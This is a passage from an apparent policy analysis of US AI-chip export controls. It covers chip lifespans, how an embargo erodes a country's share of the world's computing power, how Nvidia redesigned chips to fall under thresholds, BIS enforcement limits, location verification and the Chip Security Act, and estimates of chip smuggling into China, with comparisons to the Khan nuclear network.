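The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same rate for 16-bit arithmetic, with speed doubling every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. An old chip therefore falls behind more slowly at jobs that depend on memory, such as generating a model's answers.

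Epoch AI also measured how long developers use a chip design for the largest training runs, counting from the design's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its time. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out designs that developers were still using for such runs.

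Chips also break. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. At that rate, an owner who could not buy replacements would have about 75 per cent of the chips left after three years and 62 per cent after five. Newer chips may be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on the older A100.

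An error doesn't usually mean that a chip has failed. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on one large American system. Faults in the links between chips did not always stop a job, because the hardware could detect the error and try again. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Breakage shrinks a stock of chips slowly, and the stock declines relative to others mostly because everyone else keeps buying chips.

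### A frozen stock in a growing world

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at the same rate.

Suppose a country holds 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is roughly China's share of what the world has added since 2022. A perfect embargo then stops it from getting any more. Three years contain four nine-month doublings:

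share after three years = 10% ÷ 2⁴ = 10% ÷ 16 ≈ 0.6%

The country still has all its chips, but its share is a sixteenth of what it was.

Some chips get through real embargoes, and the target country can make some itself. If the world starts with 100 units of computing power, it has 1,600 after three years, of which 1,500 are new. The target country starts with 10 units and adds whatever it can buy, smuggle or make.

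| What the country gets | Its stock after three years | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and 9% of its chips fail each year | 7.5 | 0.5% |
| Nothing, and no chips fail | 10 | 0.6% |
| 5 units every year | 25 | 1.6% |
| 3% of the world's new chips | 55 | 3.4% |
| 10% of the world's new chips | 160 | 10% |

By the third year the original 10 units hardly matter, and the country's share has moved most of the way to its share of new chips. A fixed supply of 5 units a year looks generous at first but soon becomes trivial. The country can hold its position only if its supply grows as fast as the world's.

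China probably produces about 3 per cent of the world's new computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 and of their respective shares of the Chinese and world totals. If China relied only on its own chips, its share of the world's total computing power would gradually fall from about 10 per cent towards 3 per cent. If smugglers brought in an amount equal to domestic production, its share would settle at about 6 per cent.

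All of this depends on how fast world capacity grows. Growth in quarterly sales has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, enters the figures. If world capacity doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, a fixed stock's share of it would fall to a quarter of its starting level in three years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share would fall to about a thirty-sixth.

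The same growth makes past leaks smaller by comparison. By Epoch AI's estimates, the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the October 2023 ban had the computing power of about 155,000 H100s. That was a sixth of the H100s it had sold elsewhere by the end of 2023, but is about a tenth of what the Colossus 2 data centre has today. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have been two-thirds of Nvidia's 2023 sales of H100s outside China, but are less than 3 per cent of its expected output for 2026.

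An embargo's gains are just as easily lost, and one lapse could largely undo the lead gained from three years of strict enforcement. If the country whose share had fallen to 0.6 per cent could again buy a tenth of the world's new chips, its share would be back above 5 per cent within nine months.

### Thresholds that go out of date

An entry for maraging steel on a nuclear control list stays useful for decades because the material requirements for centrifuge rotors haven't changed since the 1970s. Controls on computing have always been less stable than that.

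*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that CoCom, the Western alliance that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, controlled even typewriters in its early years. Its lists also gave sellers a reason to pass off new products as old ones. In the early 1980s, Japan's trade ministry registered advanced machine tools bound for the Soviet Union as older models that CoCom did not control, and the tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

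Western governments came to rely on processing-speed limits to control computer exports, but ordinary computers kept exceeding them, even after the Cold War. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under American export limits, which the US government raised several times over the next few years.

The chip rules of October 2022 had the opposite problem, because they missed products that Nvidia had redesigned to fall outside them. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the rules covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia needed to get below only one of these thresholds, so it slowed the connections between its chips and kept most of their processing speed.

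| Chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | On sale | Computing power per chip (H100 = 1) | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connections to other chips | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32, the same as the A100 | 121,000 |
| H800 | Connections, and 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 1 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Arithmetic speed | From February 2024; banned April 2025 | 0.15 | 963,000 in 2024 |

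The October 2023 revision dropped the test of connection speed and introduced performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), so that sellers could not get around the limit by offering smaller chips in larger numbers. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, or 15% of an H100's, just below the 2,400 at which the revised rules began to cover large chips. The H20 kept fast memory, which the rules did not measure, so it was better at running models than its TPP suggests.

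Nvidia adapted faster than the regulators did. The A800 was on sale within three months of the first rules and the H20 about four months after the second. BIS took a year to ban the A800 and H800, and 14 months to ban the H20. Still, the second round of rules limited chip performance more than the first. An H800 did as much arithmetic as an H100, but Epoch AI calculates that H20s offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

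A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. In 2022 the best chip on the market, the H100, had a TPP about 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. By 2025 the best was Nvidia's B300, at nearly 12 times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, then the best chip China could legally buy, and that permission to sell the H200 reduced that ratio to 3.54. Meanwhile, ordinary chips get closer to the limit. If performance grows 1.6-fold a year, a product line with a tenth of the permitted performance reaches the limit in about five years.

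Officials who want to keep a rival a fixed distance behind should raise the limit on chip performance as the best chips improve, but those who want to keep a particular capability out of reach should lower the limit as algorithms improve. No single limit can achieve both aims for long, and the US has never clearly chosen between them in its rules.

Frequent revision let BIS close the H800 gap after a year, and the chips already sold mattered less with each year that followed. Nuclear suppliers had no similar way to limit the damage from the centrifuge designs that Khan sold. But every revision also reopens the argument over whether to sell at all. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A bad rule is easier to fix in chip controls than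 in nuclear controls, but chip controls depend much more on who is in office.

### Old chips still run models

A country whose share of the world's computing power has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent can still run every model it could run before, and improved algorithms probably let it run better ones.

Investors disagree about how long old chips stay worth running. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund manager Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of spreading the expense of their chips over too many years, which he estimated would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily says chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a chip becomes nearly worthless once powering and cooling it costs more than its output sells for.

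There is also good evidence that older chips can stay in demand. Digital Citizen reports that rents for A100s and H100s rose in 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 15,327 citations of the A100, which dates from 2020, in research papers, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200. The A100's count was about the same as a year earlier, while citations of the V100, a generation older, fell by 34 per cent.

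Both sides are mostly asking what an old chip is worth to someone who could buy a new one. A company under an embargo cannot buy a new one, and computing power sells for more where it is scarce. Chips therefore stay worth running for longer in the country the controls target, and depreciation figures from American companies probably overstate how quickly a leaked chip stops being useful there.

The country can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity, as Epoch AI's figures for each chip's rated power show:

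- One H100 draws 700 watts.
- Matching it takes about 3.2 A100s, which draw 1,270 watts.
- Matching it with H20s takes about 6.7, which draw 2,670 watts.

A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. On that basis, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 would cost about $1,000 a year to run, and enough H20s to match it would cost about $3,700. Buying those H20s would cost about $80,000, against $26,000 for the H100. The extra electricity cost is modest compared with that of the extra chips, and a sufficiently motivated government could pay for both.

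Combining old chips works better for running models than for training them. A large training run needs all its chips working at once, and the more chips it uses, the more often one fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a cluster of 3,000 processors that averaged at best 56.6 hours between failures. If failures are independent, a cluster ten times as large would average less than six hours. Developers save their progress often and restart after a failure, so failures slow a run but don't rule it out.

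Ansari notes that export controls rely on some way of stopping buyers from pooling weaker chips but do not provide one. Poor coordination among the buyers may prevent some of this pooling. Galeev and Sastry found that a Soviet truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Olympic committee could all be pursuing the same IBM computer, and they see similar waste in the chips that Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled. Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better than Moscow coordinated its ministries, and if it succeeds, the old chips will be worth more.

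## Finding forbidden sales in a mass market

Officials can enforce a limit on chip sales only if they can tell a forbidden sale from a permitted one. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem but far fewer sales to examine.

### A few hundred reactors and millions of chips

About 440 power reactors operate in some 30 countries, so a company that makes reactor vessels can name nearly all its possible customers. An order from a country with no reactor programme stands out. Orders for centrifuge rotors are rarer, because few companies and governments enrich uranium.

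AI chips are a mass-market product. Nvidia alone should make about 5.9 million in 2026, or roughly 16,000 a day, and many pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro build them into servers, distributors resell the servers, and cloud companies rent them out. Each seller may know only the next buyer. The November 2026 rule begins to apply at 758 H100s, which would fill about 95 eight-chip servers and cost about $20 million. A national laboratory or a large bank might place such an order.

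Chip companies used to track sensitive shipments by hand, which nobody can do for millions of chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees watching a production run, following the chips to their destination and accounting for every sealed crate.

A flagged order is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing when honest buyers make up more of the market. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a screening method flags 90 per cent of illicit orders and 5 per cent of honest ones. A nuclear supplier with 20 orders, two of them from a weapons programme, would flag about two illicit orders and one honest one. Chip sellers with 10,000 orders, 100 of them from smugglers, would flag 90 illicit orders and 495 honest ones. About two-thirds of the nuclear supplier's flags would be correct, compared with less than a sixth of the chip sellers'.

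### Lists, promises and refusals

Nuclear suppliers start with item lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list describes goods by performance. It covers maraging steel only above a certain strength and frequency converters only above a certain frequency, so most trade in steel and motor controls is unaffected. Lists work for chips too, and sellers find them easy to apply because a few companies design the powerful chips and know their exact specifications. But unlike listed steel, which is a niche product, a listed chip may be the best-selling one on the market, so knowing that a chip is listed is little help in judging whether a particular sale is dangerous.

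Catch-all controls cover goods that fall below the control list's limits. NSG members agreed to adopt them in 2004, in response to buyers who bought ordinary pumps and machine tools instead of listed ones. These controls have never worked especially well, because they depend on what the exporter knows, and a pump maker with thousands of customers has little reason to suspect a new one. US rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which gives sellers some reason to ask about their buyers.

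Chips need a great deal of electricity, which gives chip sellers a clue that pump makers lack. At about 1,400 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, 758 H100s need roughly a megawatt. If a customer cannot say which building will supply that power, the seller has good grounds to refuse. The purpose of the chips is much harder to establish, because a data centre can run a hospital's software one day and train a military model on the same chips the next.

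Suppliers also ask for end-user statements, in which the buyer promises not to resell the goods or use them for weapons. A dishonest buyer will sign one, so its main value is as a false statement that prosecutors can cite. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, proposes checking such statements against company records and using software to look for hidden owners. These checks work as well for chips as for nuclear goods, but they cannot reveal what the customer does after the sale.

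Finally, NSG members notify one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and the others are expected to consult them before approving the same one. This stops a buyer who is refused in Germany from trying Switzerland. Sharing refusals matters less for chips, since one American agency licenses exports of nearly all the leading designs. The closest American equivalent is the BIS list of restricted buyers, whose effectiveness depends on the government's willingness to add names. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that members of Congress have criticised the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies. A smuggler can also evade the list by registering a new company.

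### Inspectors and radiation detectors

IAEA safeguards depend on states declaring their nuclear material, and no state has agreed to declare its chips. US officials instead carry out end-use checks, in which an officer visits a foreign buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. A check can establish that the servers were in the building that day, but it doesn't provide a continuous record of where they are. In mainland China, checks also need the government's cooperation. Ansari notes that the chip rules depend on verifying buyers and uses after the sale but provide no way to do so.

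Border radiation detectors are the only nuclear control tool that is useless for chips. They also miss most of what nuclear suppliers try to control, because items such as rotor tubes and high-strength aluminium aren't radioactive. Officials have had to look for centrifuge parts through paperwork, intelligence and tips from sellers, and they have to look for chips the same way.

### The agency that has to check

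BIS does this work for every dual-use product that the United States controls. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If each officer inspected one site on each of the year's 250 working days, they would make 3,000 checks. The IAEA actually carries out about that many a year for nuclear material alone.

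Auditors have found problems with the checks that do take place. In a May 2026 review of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and did not always create an investigative lead after an unfavourable one. A month later the same office (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, and found that managers had not made sure the open checks it reviewed were carried out. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had earlier blamed Congress for underfunding BIS, which made few checks even in countries known for passing chips on to Russia.

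Congress has begun to give BIS more money, though more slowly than the administration wanted. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026 and Congress provided $235 million. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. These include 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Avellar expects the agency to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the request.

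Penalties have grown faster than staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts them at about $324 million for 2025, an 18-fold increase. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, reasonably called the earlier penalties "anemic" before a House committee (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Fines of that size can deter an established server maker, but they have little effect on a shell company that can close the next day. The penalty total also doesn't show how many violations went unnoticed.

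Kessler also testified that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Torres Trade Law. New technology for detecting smuggling will therefore help less than it seems unless BIS also gets the staff to pursue the leads it produces.

### Registries, audits and signal delay

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after they are first exported. American authorities have tried hiding tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can help with a shipment that officials already suspect, but one in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server.

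A registry like the one Belfield proposes would cover every chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that BIS could use its existing powers to make sellers report each export and change of owner. But a registry can't show where a chip is, and to find that out someone has to look at the chip or exchange signals with it.

An audit is less work than it sounds, because the auditor doesn't have to find every chip. If 5 per cent of a data centre's registered chips are missing and the auditor picks serial numbers at random, the chance of missing the problem is:

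chance that every chip checked is present = 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number checked

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, even in a hall that holds 10,000. If only 1 per cent are missing, the auditor has to check about 300. The auditor needs a registry to draw the sample from, and the operator must not know in advance which chips the auditor will ask to see. Travel and staff are expensive, so Avellar would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. Video tours are cheaper but easier to stage, including with AI-generated footage.

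Signal delay offers a way to check far more often. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and have to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without copying the secret key to another device. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that such checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that chip companies could add them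 in software at fairly low cost. Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in, though checks from servers in other places could narrow down its location.

*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared these methods with several others in September 2026. It preferred signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

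One of those shortcomings is that a chip can't reply if it is broken or stored in a crate or warehouse. At the annual failure rate of 9 per cent that Meta found, about 90,000 of every million chips abroad would break each year and stop replying. A smuggler could disconnect a chip and report it as broken, so officials would also need to verify the disposal of broken chips.

A correct location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to treat location as proof of lawful use, but location can still help catch smuggling, because a chip registered in Singapore that replies from Shenzhen is suspicious whoever is using it.

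### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering making such checks compulsory since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a further revised version to the House version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

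The June text would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. After that, anyone who exports a covered data-centre chip, or transfers one abroad, would need a way to verify that nobody had diverted it to China or another country under an American arms embargo. Commerce could accept any of several methods:

- periodic audits at the customer's site
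- declarations by a company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- another method that gives Commerce "significant confidence"

Commerce could also vary the requirement by region and by company. The text is considerably looser than the original bill.

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic checks | 180 days | One year |
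| Method | Location verification | Any of the methods above |
| Reporting of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Commerce may require it |
| First study of stronger methods | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| Requiring those stronger methods | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which could disable a chip remotely, or physical changes to chips for location checks. The system would therefore detect a smuggled chip but leave it running, unlike the location-based shutdown that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. The requirement would not cover chips already abroad unless someone transferred them again. That gap should matter less each year, as newer chips come to make up most of the world's computing power.

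Industry's main objection to the tracking mandates is feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The basic technology seems to exist, but nobody has tested it against owners who want to defeat it.

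The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory tracking mechanism could also give attackers a new way in. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is less reassuring under the June text, which would let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of every covered chip and its user. These powers would give foreign customers who distrust the US government some reason to object.

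Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are optional and only "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors also make random visits. An operator that knows the inspection date could borrow servers to fill the empty racks. Rehman also objects that Commerce may decide not to keep the record of chips and users, and that stronger methods might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes. The criticism about random visits is right, but Commerce could require them in its regulations without changing the bill. The possible lack of a record is more serious, because without one an auditor has no independent list to sample from.

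Reports in July said that the Senate's leading amendment to its defence bill would include the Act. Negotiators were still working on the bill in November and expected to publish the final text in December.

### What it costs to control end use

The lesson that governments should control end use as well as listed items also applies to chips. End-use controls may matter more for chips than for nuclear exports, because a list of controlled items cannot distinguish a dangerous buyer of a mass-market product from thousands of harmless ones. But inspectors can rarely see what a chip is computing, so in practice controlling end use means controlling who holds the chips and where. A determined customer can still change what it does with them.

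Nuclear suppliers could be cautious because the trade they were delaying was small. Chip companies have far more to lose. Nvidia faced a $5.5 billion charge in April 2025 when the United States restricted its sales to China, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS. That was the cost of stopping sales of a product outright. End-use controls let most sales continue, but they place smaller burdens on many more customers. In the screening example above, sellers delay more than five honest buyers for each smuggler they stop.

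Governments can reduce these costs by exempting small orders, as the November 2026 rule does, or by offering easier licences to customers who accept checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and looser ones that let smugglers through. The June text would have Commerce consider relaxing some controls for chips that carry the new mechanisms. This bargain is sensible if the checks work, and it resembles the NPT's offer of civil nuclear trade in return for inspection. But it could make smuggling easier if exports rise before BIS has enough investigators to follow up the alerts.

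## Smuggling networks and how much they move

Abdul Qadeer Khan's associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before Western governments broke up the network in 2003 and 2004. The networks that carry AI chips into China also rely on middlemen and busy ports, so the advice to watch both seems to apply to them too. But chip smugglers sell a finished product to a country that already knows how to use it, which affects how much they can sell and how much each lost shipment matters.

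### How Khan's network supplied Libya

The network began as Pakistan's own purchasing operation. After Khan came home from the Netherlands in 1975 with Urenco's designs, Pakistani agents, some of them based in embassies, bought parts and machines from European companies. Khan later sold the same designs and contacts to other governments. Iran told inspectors that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a middleman around 1987, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

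By the time Libya placed its main order, the network had spread the work over several countries. Khan's deputy, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, managed orders and payments from Dubai, where he ran a computer company. A Malaysian engineering firm machined aluminium parts, workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a South African firm built the pipework that carries uranium gas into and out of centrifuges. European engineers, some of whom had supplied Pakistan since the 1970s, found machine tools and supervised production. Many of the parts then passed through Dubai, a major transit port in the United Arab Emirates, which had no general export-control law until 2007.

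Each workshop handled only a few parts, so none had to know what the whole order was for. The Malaysian firm said it believed it was working for the oil and gas industry. The arrangement was also vulnerable, because only a handful of people understood the complete design and most of what they ordered came together in one city.

Libya was trying to buy a complete programme. Nuclear Engineering International gives the main deliveries:

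- In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges, a Pakistani version of an early Urenco machine, and most of the parts for 200 more.
- In September 2000 it received two of the more advanced P-2 machines for testing, along with small cylinders of uranium gas.
- From December 2002 it began to receive parts for a further 10,000 P-2s.

The network also supplied a machine shop, training on several continents and documents for a weapon design, reportedly for about $100 million in all.

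The centrifuges Libya ordered were far more dangerous than the ones it could have used. If the P-2s had each produced 2 to 5 SWU a year, like the designs Khan saw in the Netherlands, 10,000 of them could have enriched enough uranium for four to ten bombs a year. The 220 older machines would have taken nearly 30 years to enrich enough for one bomb if each had produced 0.8 SWU a year, as Iran's version later did.

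American and British intelligence services had been following the shipments. In October 2003 they traced a load of Malaysian-made parts to Dubai and on to the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. The ship's owner agreed to divert it to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another container, which reached Libya the following March. By then Libya had renounced its weapons programmes, and it reported the parts to inspectors.

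### Where chips leave the legal trade

Chip smugglers don't need workshops. Their trade starts when someone buys AI servers legally and sends them on to China without a licence.

CNAS distinguishes two main routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a front company sets up as a genuine cloud provider, buys in bulk from server makers or chip companies, and sends some of the chips to China. The second route is harder to detect because a data centre company has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips and may use most of them lawfully.

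Selling the chips inside China is easy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips that the United States controls, so dealers can advertise. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. One broker reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which works out to $50,000 a chip, about twice the ordinary price. Epoch AI puts resale prices in general at up to double the manufacturer's. For a Chinese buyer, the export ban therefore works partly like a tax of up to 100 per cent, which a well-funded AI company may be willing to pay.

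Chip smuggling is also profitable, and the budget for policing it is small. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, when BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

The largest American prosecution concerns Super Micro servers. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, the Justice Department accuses several of the company's employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who sent them on to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. US authorities have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

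Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over server purchases worth around $390 million, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2026 the case had grown to four people and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the defendants lied to the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would hold or use the servers. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. In November, Singapore charged a fifth person and two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

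These are fraud charges because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A buyer who tells a supplier the truth and then re-exports the servers may break American law without breaking Singapore's. The prosecutions therefore rest on the buyers' false end-user statements.

Malaysia has gone further, requiring a permit since July 2025 to export, re-export or tranship powerful American AI chips. Customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October the authorities stopped another shipment, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Both shipments had false customs declarations and were bound for elsewhere in Asia.

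Many known shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is little more than the price of one eight-chip server. An investigator could spend months on such a case and recover only a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data centre.

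### How many chips get through

Researchers estimate the total from the cases that come to light, because nobody has a direct count. CNAS modelled its two routes using press reports about front companies and the sizes of their orders. It ran the model many times with different plausible values for each unknown (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, though the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent. As a rough check, CNAS also added up the stock online sellers claimed to hold in December 2024, which came to around 100,000 H100s.

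Epoch AI covered both 2024 and 2025 and approached the total from two directions. The first estimate starts with indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal trade:

chips smuggled = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that, and the investigations into both are unfinished, so the total could change a great deal.

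The detection rate matters even more. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible. It chose 25 per cent as the most likely figure partly because researchers on tax evasion and corporate fraud have found detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders.

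The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The total therefore ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The simulation rarely combines such extremes, but multiplying two uncertain numbers makes the total more uncertain than either one. Epoch AI then added chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, and combined the two estimates.

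| Estimate through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| From diverted shipments | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either estimate's own range because the model averages the two results, which lets their errors partly cancel. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors are independent. Both estimates rely on some of the same news stories, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the last row shows.

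The CNAS and Epoch AI medians are closer than they look, because the first counts chips in one year and the second counts computing power over two. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. Its median rises to 280,000 chips in 2025, but the smuggled computing power triples, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers began moving Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. A ChinaTalk analyst who extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range.

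Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

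But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, and two customs services may classify the same machine differently. One country might record a server that goes through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while the other records it as an import from Malaysia. None of these reasons seems likely to explain a sixfold difference alone, but together they could explain part of it.

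If all of the missing $3.2 billion was spent on servers with the same prices and mix of chips as those in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. This figure fits the other estimates reasonably well and makes the lowest ones harder to believe. The shipment that Malaysia stopped in October 2026 was worth about 0.4 per cent of the missing $3.2 billion.

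### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company founded in 2023, has reportedly imported more Nvidia hardware than any other firm in South-East Asia. Officials disagree about whether it sent any chips to China.

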